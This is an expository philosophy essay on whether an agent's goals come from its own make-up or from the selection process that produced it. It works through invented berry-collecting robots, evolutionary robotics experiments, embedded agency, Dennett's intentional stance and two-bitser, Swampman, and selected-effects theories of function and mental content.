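# Whether an agent's goals are fixed from within or by the process that selected it

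## The question, and what "from within" can mean

Biologists, philosophers of mind and computer scientists all explain what certain systems do by naming a goal. A squirrel buries nuts to have food in winter, and a chess program gives up a pawn to win the game. Many of these systems were produced by a process that kept some variants and discarded others. Natural selection produced the squirrel in this way, and training produces neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on the strengths of many internal connections). The criterion the process selects by need not match the goal that people see in the product. Natural selection favoured squirrels that left descendants, yet few people would say that a squirrel burying a nut is trying to have descendants. The squirrel's goal might be a fact about the squirrel, a fact about the process that produced squirrels, or only a useful description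 for observers. Philosophers have argued over versions of this question for about half a century, and artificial intelligence researchers have more recently studied it with formal tools.

An invented case illustrates the difficulty. A hundred small wheeled robots gather berries in a walled yard, which they enter one at a time. Each has a camera, a scoop and a simple neural network that turns camera images into movements. An automatic station at the gate tests every delivery and adds one to the robot's score for each ripe berry. At the end of the round, the station makes ten copies of each of the ten highest-scoring robots' networks, with small random changes, and erases the rest. In this yard, every ripe berry is red and nothing else is. The first robots move around haphazardly, but after many rounds the robots drive straight to red things and carry them to the gate.

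The robots' most obvious goal is ripe berries, but it could also be red objects, a high score, or copies of themselves. The red objects around them are the ripe berries, so a robot that wanted either would fetch the same things. Only deliveries of ripe berries raise the score, and only a high score leads to copying, so a robot that wanted a high score or copies of itself would make the same trips. A complete log of the robots' movements would therefore fit all four goals equally well.

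This network may well be too small to have copying as its goal, but anyone who argues this is relying on what is inside the robot rather than on its behaviour.

Rolling a red ball into the yard doesn't obviously help either. If the robot fetches it, someone who thinks its goal is red objects will count that as a success, while someone who thinks its goal is ripe berries will count it as a mistake, like a person taking crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat. To tell which of them is right, we would already need to know the robot's goal, which is what the test was meant to find out.

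Real experiments come close to this. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe a population of 100 robots in a dark arena with a "nest", a black patch in one corner with a light behind it. Each trial lasted 150 cycles of sensing and moving. A simulated battery ran flat after 50 cycles, but crossing the patch recharged it. The experimenters scored the robots on wheel speed and distance from the walls. The score did not include reaching the nest, and robots gained very little by staying there because it was close to the walls. After 200 generations the best robots roamed widely, returned to the nest with about a tenth of their charge left, and stayed only long enough to turn round. One could say their goal was the nest, a charged battery, or speed. *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* uses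 a selection rule closer to the berry yard's. Fitness was the number of items that a group brought to the nest, and the chance of being copied rose in proportion to it. Cue and target can also differ in such experiments, as in a foraging experiment described in *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, where the arena also held poison sources indistinguishable from the food.

### The terms

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. An *agent* is then a system whose outputs we can explain as steering of this kind. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) lists seven definitions before adding its own. The definition from Abel and colleagues is broad enough to count the berry robots as agents without settling what their goal is. To *individuate* an agent's goal is to say which of several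 goals that fit the same behaviour the agent has.

The station at the gate is a *selector*, meaning that it keeps some variants and discards others according to their effects. Breeders, natural selection and training procedures are also selectors. *Fitness* is the quantity that determines which variants a selector keeps. For the berry robots, it is the number of ripe berries, and in biology it is reproductive success. A *reward function* assigns numbers to states or actions, and an agent learns or acts to make those numbers large. The berry robots have no reward function, because the station's count never reaches their networks. If an engineer wired the count back into each robot, so that the robot's connections changed after every delivery, the same number would serve as fitness between rounds and as reward within them.

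A *policy* is the full rule for how a system would act after any sequence of inputs, including inputs that never arrive. A robot's behavior in the yard shows only a small part of its policy. Two robots could act identically on every trip they ever made and still have different policies, which would lead them to act differently if somebody planted a berry that ripens yellow.

An *embedded agent* is a physical part of the world it acts on, produced by processes in that world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the idea by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy is an embedded agent, part of the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined channels for input and output, she is smaller than her environment and made of the same sort of parts, and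 she can reason about herself and improve herself. (The berry robots are also embedded, since they are bits of matter in a yard, but they do not reason about themselves.) A theorist can simply write Alexei's goal into the description of the player. Emmy must have her goal because of how some physical things are arranged, or because of how they came to be arranged that way, and one can ask which.

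Demski and Garrabrant consider the selector from the designer's point of view. A search for something good at making pizza may find a system that enjoys kneading dough. The system's own objective must have helped with making pizza in the cases the search checked, or the search would have dropped it, but that objective will tend to be easier than the search's and in general different from it. Dough is related to pizza here as red objects are to ripe berries. This description assumes that the system has an objective of its own to compare with the search's, which is the point in dispute.

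A second weakness is that the selector's own goal is open to interpretation. Demski and Garrabrant treat evolution as a maximiser of reproductive fitness, but grant in a footnote that one can also think of it as optimising many other things, or nothing. This does not matter for their purposes, but it matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to determine the robots' goal by looking at the selector. The robots that were copied in the yard were the ones that brought in red things, so the selector could be described as optimising for that.

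### Three senses of "from within"

Someone who holds that an agent's goals come from within may have any of three claims in mind.

In one sense, an agent's goals are fixed from within if any physically identical agent must share them, however different their histories. Philosophers have worked out this idea for the content of mental states, which is what a belief, a desire or an intention is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains it with a penny. The penny's shape is intrinsic, since any exact duplicate would share it, but its being in someone's pocket is not, since a duplicate could be elsewhere. Content is "narrow" if any exact duplicate of the thinker would share it. Whether desires have any such content is controversial. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, cites a 2009 survey in which a bare majority of philosophers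 called themselves externalists, meaning that they denied that a thinker's intrinsic properties always settle what their thoughts are about.

Another claim is that someone could determine an agent's goals by studying its insides. The remaining claim is that the agent sets its own goals, or at least represents them, so that something in it stands for the outcome and guides what it does.

The robots show that a goal can be internal in some of these senses but not others, though the senses are easy to confuse. In a very simple robot, red light on the left of the camera drives the right wheel and red light on the right drives the left wheel, so the robot turns toward red. An engineer can see this in a minute, and any duplicate would do the same. If steering of that kind is enough for a goal, this robot's goal is internal by both the duplicate test and the inspection test. But nothing in the robot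 represents a red object as the thing to reach, and the robot has not set itself any goal, so there is no authorship.

A robot with a large network that learns during its day in the yard, forming new targets as it goes, has as good a claim to authorship as any machine of its size. Its connection strengths may well settle what it will pursue next, in which case a duplicate would pursue the same. But an engineer looking at ten thousand connection strengths may be able to read nothing from them. No actual inspector has unlimited time and a complete theory. An inspector who had both could work out whatever the robot's insides settle, so for her a yes on duplicates would bring a yes on inspection.

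In the opposite case, inspection works but the duplicate claim fails. A second yard has never contained a berry, and its station counts red plastic tokens. By a fluke, one robot there ends up physically identical to one from the berry yard. If past selection fixes goals, the berry-yard robot is after berries and its double is after tokens. Philosophers who tie mental content to selection tend to agree that physical replicas "from the skin in" can differ in what their mental states refer to, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. An engineer who has only worked in the berry yard can still open its robots and correctly identify their goal as ripe berries every time.

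Gertler reports an analogy from the philosopher Donald Davidson that fits the engineer's situation. A sunburn is located on the skin, but it is a sunburn only because the sun caused it, and something else could cause identical damage. A doctor can still recognise sunburn by looking, because the sun nearly always causes that sort of damage in the patients she sees. Likewise, an engineer may be able to identify an agent's goal reliably from its internals in the setting where she learned to do so, but this doesn't show that the internals make it the agent's goal.

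Authorship does not imply the duplicate claim either. If both robots have a memory slot that holds a pattern for the thing to fetch, each represents its goal. But on the selection view, the same pattern stands for berries in one robot and tokens in the other.

### Inside what?

All three claims presuppose a line between the agent and everything else. Duplicates have to match on the agent's side of it, the inspector has to look on that side, and the goal has to originate there. Gertler argues that philosophers have never had a single workable way to draw this line for thinkers. The skin can't serve as the line. She discusses a thought experiment by Katalin Farkas about twins in 1750, one with meningitis and the other with a different disease that nobody at the time could distinguish from it. If this difference changes what the twins think about when they say "meningitis", it does so just as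 a difference in the outside world would, although the bacteria are inside their heads. And on the "extended mind" view of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, something outside the skin, such as a notebook used as memory, can be part of the thinker.

The robots raise a cruder version of the same problem. Suppose they find their way using dabs of paint they leave on the wall. If the paint counts as part of a robot's memory, duplicating the robot requires duplicating the wall as well. Otherwise, two duplicate robots can drive to different places. The boundary could also be drawn widely enough to include the station. If an observer decides where to draw it, then what counts as "inside" depends on the observer, and so does any goal fixed from inside, even if the wiring diagram is objective. Abel and colleagues accept this and also hold that every judgment about agency is relative to a reference frame,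 which includes the boundary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of perspective and not of the system.

One possible solution is to look for *self-bounded* systems, whose boundaries are set by their own organisation rather than by an observer. A cell that builds and repairs its membrane is a standard example. An essay on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) argues that most formal accounts of rational agents overlook that living systems require and maintain boundaries. A later instalment, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, makes this maintenance part of its definition, in which the boundary and its contents together carry out a decision-making process that maintains the boundary. A berry robot fails this test because a factory made its casing and nothing the robot does keeps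 it in repair. The test would remove the need for an observer to choose a cell's boundary, but it would not determine which of the goals that fit the cell's behaviour is the cell's own.

### Four answers

One answer is that the selection process fixes the goal. On this view, the robots' goal is whatever effect caused their predecessors to be copied, which is the idea behind selected-effects functions.

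"From within" can also mean that the agent's present organisation fixes its goal. The organisational account ties function to the upkeep of a self-maintaining system, so it might imply that the berry robots have no goal.

A third answer is based on causal structure. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way, and its goal as the outcome to which it would adapt.

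On the last view, which comes from the intentional stance, an agent's goal is determined by an observer's best explanation of its behavior. "Ripe berries" and "red objects" might explain and predict everything the robot does equally well, and if so, on this view there is no further fact about which of them it is after.

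## Thought experiments about machines and duplicates

The intentional stance comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who began with a practical matter: how people manage to predict what complicated things will do. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of doing it. From the *physical stance*, one works out what a thing consists of and what is acting on it, and applies the laws of physics. A cook does this in a small way when she expects a pot to burn if she leaves it on the heat. From the *design stance*, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its design is meant to make it do. Almost anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. (If someone fills the clock with liquid helium, it's back to physics.)

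To take the *intentional stance* toward something is to treat it as a rational agent. An observer works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. By default, the observer assumes it has true beliefs about whatever it has encountered that matters to it. If it is a person, the observer also assumes basic desires, such as those for food, comfort and survival. False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation. A chess player takes this stance when she predicts that the program won't capture her knight because it would lose a rook.

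Dennett holds that all there is to having beliefs and desires is behaving in ways that can be reliably predicted by attributing them. One worry is that everything would then qualify. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. Dennett excludes the lectern because these attributions add no predictive power. We already knew that it would do nothing, and chose its desires to match.

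Another worry is that a clever enough observer would not need the intentional stance. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict Wall Street's closing prices days ahead by tracking every particle there. A stockbroker could order 500 shares of General Motors with any of countless different finger movements and sounds, and the market would carry on in the same way after each. Dennett argues that Martians who saw only particles would miss what these movements and sounds have in common. So an observer can choose whether to take the stance, but she doesn't decide how well it works.

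### Patterns that save work

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses printed dots to explain how something can be a fact without being an object in the head or a matter of taste. Dennett used one program to print six frames of 900 dots, each with five black bars, and added more random noise to some than to others. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise is light, sending "five bars, with these exceptions" takes far fewer. In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that mentioning the bars saves nothing. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data in full, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

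Dennett then extends the argument from dots to goals using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their eight neighbours are on. This rule is the grid's only law of physics, and it is fully known. One could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of these cells, though it would take trillions of them. Someone who didn't know what it was would see only flickering dots, but someone who did could ignore the dots, work out White's best move, and predict the configuration that stands for that move. Dennett argues that it is correct to say the computer is trying to achieve checkmate, because saying so picks out a pattern that saves an enormous amount of description and calculation.

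This gives a test for whether a system has some goal, but it does much less to determine which goal the system has. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and allows for few. Both get rich, and there may be no reason to call either wrong. Two people predicting the berry robots would be in the same position, because "it fetches red things" and "it fetches ripe berries" shorten the log of the robots' trips by the same amount.

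Dennett accepted in 1981 that two interpretations can be equally good and better than all others, and that there is then no further fact about which is right. But he expects such ties to matter little for complicated systems, and uses a thermostat to explain why. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its inner state is hardly about temperature. Dennett imagines adding an eye that can recognise people shivering, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also chooses its fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, there are fewer other jobs it could do without internal changes. Eventually, he thinks, only one interpretation remains in practice, though others are always possible in principle. If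 he is right, a simple robot's goals are vague because the robot is simple, and more complex robots in the same yard would have more definite goals.

Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist this account of patterns is, and proposes a stricter test. He asks how hard it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having a pattern, rather than how much the pattern shortens the data. If the pattern is real, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation.

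### The coin machine in Panama

The simple thermostat could serve a different function without any internal change. In a chapter of his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett built a longer argument on a soft-drink machine with the same property, which he calls a "two-bitser".

Dennett describes a vending machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine's coin tester enters a physical state he calls Q. Some worthless metal slugs also put it into Q, and everyone would call that a mistake. But slugs cause Q by the same physical laws as quarters do, so nothing in the mechanism makes one case right and the other wrong. The machine is a quarter detector that sometimes errs, rather than a faultless detector of quarters-or-slugs, only because its designers and owners wanted it to detect quarters.

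Then someone ships the machine to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboa has a different face from the US quarter, but American mints struck the coins of 1966 to 1984 from quarter stock, and ordinary vending machines can't distinguish the two. A quarter-balboa therefore puts the machine into the same physical state as a US quarter does. In the United States this would be an error, because a quarter-balboa is a slug there. If the local drinks franchise has chosen the machine to take quarter-balboas, it is now a correct detection, and a US quarter causes an error. The machine's function has changed without any change to its parts.

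Dennett also considers the first coin the machine receives in Panama. If the franchise-holder picked the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, its response to that coin counts as a correct detection, even after ten years of service in the United States. If the machine arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, although someone may give it a new job a minute later by starting to use it.

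The machine's "perceptions" would thus fail the duplicate test, because a device built for Panama could be physically identical to the American one and still differ in what its states are about. But the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who shares much of Dennett's outlook, doubts that the example shows much. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he points out that the machine has no goal. A thermostat does something to bring about a temperature, whereas a drinks machine does nothing to get coins into itself. If its goal were to get rid of bottles, both coins would serve equally well, so accepting either one could not be a mistake.

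Bennett also thinks the two-bitser is too simple to have wants or thoughts. Under his "unity condition", talk of wants and thoughts is justified only when it unifies behaviour that nothing simpler unifies. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical. The chemical explains all of this behaviour, so saying "it wants food" adds nothing. But if an animal runs, swims, climbs or digs in response to many different smells and sounds, and these episodes share only a tendency to get it food, we need the idea of food to say what it is doing. The two-bitser fails this condition, as does a berry robot that merely turns toward red. So it matters little that we can't find errors in the two-bitser without asking its owners.

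For animals that satisfy the condition, Bennett thinks we can often find errors without appealing to owners or evolution. His example is an animal that snaps up flies and occasionally a fly-sized piece of bark that the wind blows past. It might be mistaking bark for flies, or it might be after small dark things. Bennett would look at the rest of its behavior. If it catches flies in several other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, then it is after flies, and the bark was a mistake. This partly answers the puzzle of the red ball in the berry yard. If the robot had many ways of getting berries and ignored balls elsewhere, we would have good reason to call the ball a mistake, but we can't make that comparison for a robot with a single routine.

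### The robot that guards a sleeper

Another machine in Dennett's chapter does have goals, or at least seems to. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after the capsule, and a fixed installation might be in the way of a new freeway, so you put it inside a giant robot that can move. You'll be asleep, so the robot has to find energy, notice danger and make its own plans. Other people's robots may compete with it for fuel or form alliances with it. Your robot will have to adopt goals you never thought of, and some of its projects may last a century. Another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting you.

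Whether such a robot has its own goals or only goals derived from yours depends on a distinction many philosophers draw between original and derived intentionality. *Intentionality* means being about something. A shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. A person's thought about milk seems to need no such help, and philosophers who take this at face value call its intentionality *original*. In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, Nanay (2006) credits John Searle with the argument that a computer's intentionality is parasitic on its programmer's, while ours is intrinsic to us.

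Dennett puts Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke in this camp with Searle. Despite their many disagreements, he thinks they all hold that there is a fact about what a person means, whether or not any interpreter could discover it. He illustrates the view with a planet of "schmorses", which only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell from horses. Someone moves a man there without his noticing, and he looks out of the window at a schmorse. On the camp's view, unless he is too disoriented to believe either, there is a fact about whether he wrongly believes that he sees a horse or rightly believes that he sees a schmorse. Dennett thinks there need be no such fact about the man, just as nobody in this camp would insist on one about the two-bitser.

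If every artefact has only derived intentionality, the robot's goals are derived, however clever it is. Dennett argues that ours must then be derived too. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes. On this view, we exist because our ancestors' bodies preserved genes, just as the robot exists because you wanted something to preserve you while you slept. If the robot's goals are derived because it was designed for something else's benefit, ours are derived for the same reason.

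Dennett accepts this conclusion. He holds that our intentionality comes from natural selection, which has no foresight and represents nothing. He adds that selection has left no text we could consult to learn what a trait is for. So where two accounts of a trait's purpose fit equally well, nothing determines which is right, and the same goes for what we mean. Bennett objects to that last step. He sees no reason why a derived goal should be any less definite. He also points out that people explained one another's behavior by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution.

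The argument can also run in reverse. If people have original intentionality and selection produced people, then being a selector's product doesn't rule it out, and the robot might have it too. Dretske partly agreed, telling Dennett in correspondence that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning but could not have it when it was created. Dennett replied, borrowing a point from Fodor, that any line between the learning period and what follows would be arbitrary. He added that if learning can give a state its meaning within a lifetime, selection can do the same over the history of a species.

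Even if all our goals are derived, they need not be the selector's goals. The robot can abandon the sleeper it was built to protect, and Dennett grants that people can learn to ignore preserving their genes and take up other aims.

### Nanay's objection to the parallel

Nanay denies that natural selection is to us what a programmer is to a program. A programmer's design is enough to explain what a program is for. For the parallel to hold, selection would have to be enough to explain what our minds are for, and Nanay gives two reasons to doubt that it is.

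Nanay's first objection is that Dennett needs a claim many philosophers of biology reject, that selection helps explain why an individual has its traits. Suppose a female is born with a useful mutation that her brother lacks. He dies young, and she has a daughter who inherits the mutation. Elliott Sober argues that mutation and inheritance fully explain why the daughter has it, since her uncle's death made no difference to what she inherited. On this view, selection removes some animals but doesn't give the survivors their traits. Karen Neander replies that selection does help explain traits when it is cumulative, so that each round builds on changes from earlier rounds. Nanay has himself defended a version of Neander's view for cases where resources are limited, so he objects only that Dennett relies on a disputed claim.

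Nanay's other reason concerns what makes two things the same type. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because somebody designed it, or corkscrews of its type, to do that. But selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, not yours, so your heart gets its function from theirs only if it is the same type of organ. Shape can't establish that, since a fish's heart has a different structure from yours and a malformed heart is still a heart. Appealing to function would be circular, because function is what selection was supposed to explain. Common descent isn't enough either, because an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian share a descent but are different types of limb. Counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, Nanay argues, because we class the eagle's eye with the amphibian's, which is just as old. The difference is that selection went on favouring eyes for seeing but began to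 favour forelimbs for flying, and that explanation relies on function again.

If this objection works, it threatens every theory on which past selection fixes function, including Dennett's. It may be possible to avoid the objection by tracing the whole line of forelimbs by descent, without sorting them into legs and wings, and asking what selection has favoured them for over a set number of recent generations. This defines "recent" without referring to function, but someone would still have to choose the number. Nanay claims only that Dennett's argument fails, not that computers can't think or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

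### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and the matter there forming, by chance, an exact physical copy of a living person. The copy, known as Swampman, has no designer or ancestors, but it walks, talks, and laughs when tickled. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) adds that a fly is annoying the original person when the copy appears. The original is about to wave the fly away, and the copy's hand starts to make the same movement. This raises the question of whether the copy wants to get rid of a fly.

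If present make-up fixes goals, Swampman shares the goals of the person it copies, at least if their surroundings match, because whatever is moving the original's hand is also there in the copy. If history fixes goals, Swampman does not share them, because it has never learned anything and has no ancestors that survived by driving off insects. Davidson himself accepted that its states would not be about anything. Ordinary cases don't force this choice, because creatures with our make-up also have our sort of history, and an observation that supports one view usually supports the other. The second yard's robot, the accidental double of one from the berry yard, separated make-up from history only partly, since it had a history of its own. Swampman separates them completely because it has our make-up and no history.

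Lalor illustrates the case for the historical view with hearts. He supposes that the original is having a heart attack when his copy, Swampman, appears, and that both clutch their chests. Something is wrong with the original's heart, because hearts are supposed to pump blood. On the historical view, nothing is wrong with Swampman's, because no history has given it a function. We think it should be pumping only because it looks like ours. The argument about beliefs and wants has the same form. A belief can be false and an attempt can fail only if there is a standard for them to meet, and only history supplies one, so Swampman has no beliefs or wants. Someone who ties function to self-maintenance would reject the claim that only history supplies a standard, since Swampman will die whatever his origins.

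Ruth Millikan and Neander defend the historical answer. According to Lalor, Millikan replies that she is giving an empirical theory of what beliefs and desires are, not analysing what people ordinarily mean by "belief" or "desire". If the theory conflicts with an intuition about Swampman, she argues, we should distrust the intuition.

Millikan and Neander also reject the compromise that Swampman could acquire goals by learning. They argue that learning has to start from simpler abilities, such as detecting edges, and that these have no function in a creature without an evolutionary past. So Swampman can't learn, in their sense. Neander says it can acquire at best "replica-beliefs" and "replica-desires". The view is consistent, but it seems to imply that a Swampman who had asked for the same birthday cake every year for forty years would never have wanted one, which is hard to accept.

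Lalor seeks a middle position. He agrees with Millikan and Neander that a state needs the right kind of causal backing to be about anything, but he sees no reason why only generations of selection or a period of learning could provide it. If there really is a fly near Swampman, its eyes follow the fly and its hand keeps waving until the fly is gone. Lalor holds that nothing in Swampman is about flies at the first instant, but that a moment later this contact has made its state about the fly. If Swampman were moved at every instant to a different planet with its own fly-like insects, it would never have enough contact with any of them. Bennett's view is similar. He requires an explanation of why an animal that has got food in many ways will find new ones, and thinks either evolution or learning can provide it. He allows for an animal that can learn but did not evolve, much like Swampman.

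Dennett's two lines of thought give different results for Swampman. Swampman has goals from the start by the test in *True Believers*, because treating it as a rational agent predicts what it does. But a thing that arrives by coincidence means nothing until someone gives it a function, by the rule for the two-bitser's first coin. Dennett also says in the same chapter that it is often better to judge a thing's function by what it can do than by what its makers intended. This fits the intentional stance better and would let Swampman keep its goals.

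### Goals we notice in ourselves

Swampman would say that it wanted the fly gone, and on the historical view it would be wrong. Most people feel that they could not be wrong about themselves in this way. Kripke, setting out an argument he has some sympathy with, calls it bizarre to suppose that we have only indirect access to what we mean by "plus". But one could apply the intentional stance to oneself and claim that even the goals we notice in ourselves are ascriptions. Part of the mind would track what the whole person does and attribute goals to that person much as an outsider would.

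Dennett describes a customer who asks for baked beans and gets the reply "How many?" Language often makes us state a more exact wish than we had, and we then come to want exactly what we stated. In such cases the report partly creates the goal. Dennett also thinks that what the sleeper's robot reported about its own states would probably be the best evidence we could easily get about them, but that we could still overrule this evidence.

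However, the claim leads to a regress if it is meant to explain what it is to have a goal. To ascribe a goal to the whole, a part must believe that the whole wants something. If that belief exists only because another part ascribes it, then that other part needs a belief too, and so on without end. Dennett's Martians face a related limit, since they might refuse to see humans as agents but can't observe, predict and make bets without treating themselves as agents.

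Dennett can stop the regress by saying that the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. But then noticing a goal doesn't make it a goal. People can also be mistaken about their goals. A woman may sincerely say that she wants to finish her novel, yet spend every free evening for ten years on something else. If she is wrong about what she wants, something other than her own ascription must make her wrong. The inward stance may well describe how people find out about their goals, and it explains how a few new ones arise, but having a goal can't consist in taking that stance.

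### What the cases can settle

These cases show the difficulties each theory faces. If selection fixes goals, then Swampman wants nothing, and a machine in Panama and its American twin can detect different things. Those who think present make-up fixes goals must explain why accepting a slug is a mistake without mentioning what the machine's owners wanted. Followers of Dennett must accept that sometimes there is no fact about which of two goals an agent has.

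It is harder to say which of these consequences is unacceptable, because people usually judge by asking which answer sounds absurd. Lalor gives a good reason to distrust that test. For Swampman, a creature made by lightning, to pass as one of us, chance would have to give it lungs that suit the local air, eyes that suit the local light and speech that matches the local language, which never happens. We learned to recognise minds in a world where everything that acts like a person also has a person's past, so we have had no practice in telling which of the two we were responding to. This casts doubt on the intuition that Swampman has a mind, and equally on the intuition that it couldn't really want anything.

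The theory's intended use may be a better guide. A neighbour wondering whether Swampman will come to dinner can ignore where it came from, but a doctor who says that its heart is failing has to consider its origin if Millikan and Neander are right about what "failing" means.

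## Functions fixed by past selection

A doctor who says a heart is failing is comparing what it does with what hearts are supposed to do. On the selected-effects account, a heart is supposed to do whatever earlier hearts did that led natural selection to keep them. Larry Wright was the first philosopher to defend this idea in detail, in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his analysis, the function of X is Z if and only if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The heart meets both conditions, since blood circulates as a result of animals having hearts, and animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood. Wright meant the formula to cover tools as well, such as a doorstop that is on the floor because it holds the door open.

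The formula does not clearly apply to broken parts. A heart that has stopped pumping no longer circulates blood, so it is unclear how circulating blood could still be its function, or how the heart could be failing at it. The formula also counts some effects as functions that are not. If a man grips a live pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets electricity through him, so that would be its function. Wright accepted this and later required the effect to be a "virtue", which for natural selection means it must be adaptive.

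Later philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, dropped the condition about present results and made selection explicit. Under Neander's 1991 definition, the function of an organism's part is to do what parts of its type did to increase the inclusive fitness (reproductive success, counting help to relatives) of the organism's ancestors, provided that this effect caused selection to favour the genes behind the part. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, quotes a more general version by Marc Artiga that doesn't mention genes. In that version, a trait has the function F if F was one of its effects, offspring tended to resemble their parents, individuals differed in whether they had a trait that did F, those that had one reproduced more, and F was part of the reason.

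The berry robots' steering networks meet these conditions for turning toward red things. Copies resembled their originals. Some networks turned the robot toward red things and others didn't, and the station made more copies of those that did, partly because of this turning.

Because a part's function depends on its ancestors, the part can have a function it is unable to perform. If a man's pineal gland can no longer secrete melatonin, secreting it is still the gland's function, so the gland is malfunctioning. Likewise, a robot with corroded wiring may drive past every berry, but its steering network still has the function of turning it toward red. Someone could take the robot apart and learn everything it is disposed to do without learning what it is failing to do, because the network's function depends on the history of earlier robots.

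Robert Cummins's rival account defines a part's function as its present contribution to some complex activity of a larger system that someone is analysing. If we choose functions from what a part can actually do, it can't have a function it is unable to perform. Some supporters reply that biology doesn't need the idea of malfunction. Others define abnormal functioning as statistically unusual functioning, but by that definition, if a disease blinded most of a species, the blind animals' eyes would be functioning normally.

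The selected-effects account also has to specify which part of the past counts. An emu's small wings no longer have the function of flight, although selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore count only recent selection, which can continue after a trait has spread to a whole species because it still removes harmful mutations. Counting only recent selection doesn't settle Nanay's question of how to decide which ancestors had the same type of limb without already knowing its function. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg reply that we can trace the line of inherited forelimbs and divide it wherever selection for a particular effect started or stopped. This avoids having to choose a number of generations, but it still requires us to identify which effect selection favoured.

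### From functions to wants

*Teleosemantics* uses functions of this kind to explain what mental states are about. Its aim, according to *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics*, is to show how the inner states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact". Functions make error possible because what causes a state can differ from what is supposed to cause it. Fodor pointed out that nobody could be wrong under the simpler theory that a state represents whatever causes it. If crumpled paper made someone think "cat", crumpled paper would be part of what that thought represents.

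Most of this work concerns belief-like states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. David Papineau, however, starts with desires. He holds that a desire's content is the effect that led past selection to favour the ability to form that desire. People desire to eat because, in their ancestors, such a desire led to eating. Beliefs get their content from the desires they work with. If someone wants food and a belief leads her to go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that must be true for the trip to satisfy her desire.

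This is the most direct way of fixing goals by selection, and it has some odd results. People often want sex without wanting babies, although babies may be what made the desire useful. Some desires, such as the desire for rain tomorrow, can't bring about their own satisfaction, so selection can't have favoured them for doing so. Other desires are new, such as the encyclopedia's example of a desire to dance round a magnolia tree on a starry night, wearing two carrots for horns and two half cabbages for breasts. The first time someone formed this desire, it would have no history of selection and therefore, on this view, no content. Papineau can reply that people build unusual desires out of concepts that got their meaning from more ordinary ones, but he then has to explain why the desire for food doesn't get its content in the same way.

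Millikan offers another account of how something new can have a function. Selection favoured the mechanisms in an octopus's skin because they produced camouflage. When an octopus settles on a seabed unlike any its ancestors met, the pattern on its skin may be new, but its function is to hide the octopus there. Millikan applies the same idea to learning. What an animal learns can have a function suited to circumstances no ancestor faced. If desires can arise in this way, selection can fix what a desire is for without having acted on that desire before.

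### The frog and the fly

The standard test case for these theories is a frog that flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its pond, such things are usually flies, which are food. When the frog swallows a small dark pellet that rolls past, it has made a mistake if its goal was food, but not if its goal was small dark things.

Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal from the frog's eye to catch prey, which she calls the signal's *consumer*. She asks what had to be true in the past when this system helped frogs to survive and reproduce. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the signal means that there is food there, and it is mistaken when a pellet triggers it. A signal does not have to be very reliable to have a meaning. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving helped when there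 was danger, even if many splashes are false alarms.

Besides food, the frog needed oxygen and gravity. Millikan can exclude these from the signal's content because they do not vary with the signal. Other conditions are harder to exclude, such as the fly being free of disease and no crow being nearby. Critics argue that, on her theory, the signal must then mean something like "uninfected food with no crow about". In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, an undated essay on Dennett, Millikan rejects "little black speck" as the content, because being a black speck played no part in how flicking its tongue helped the frog survive and reproduce. But she accepts that it is vague whether the content is a fly, nutrition for a frog or certain protein molecules, and she doubts that any principle could remove the vagueness.

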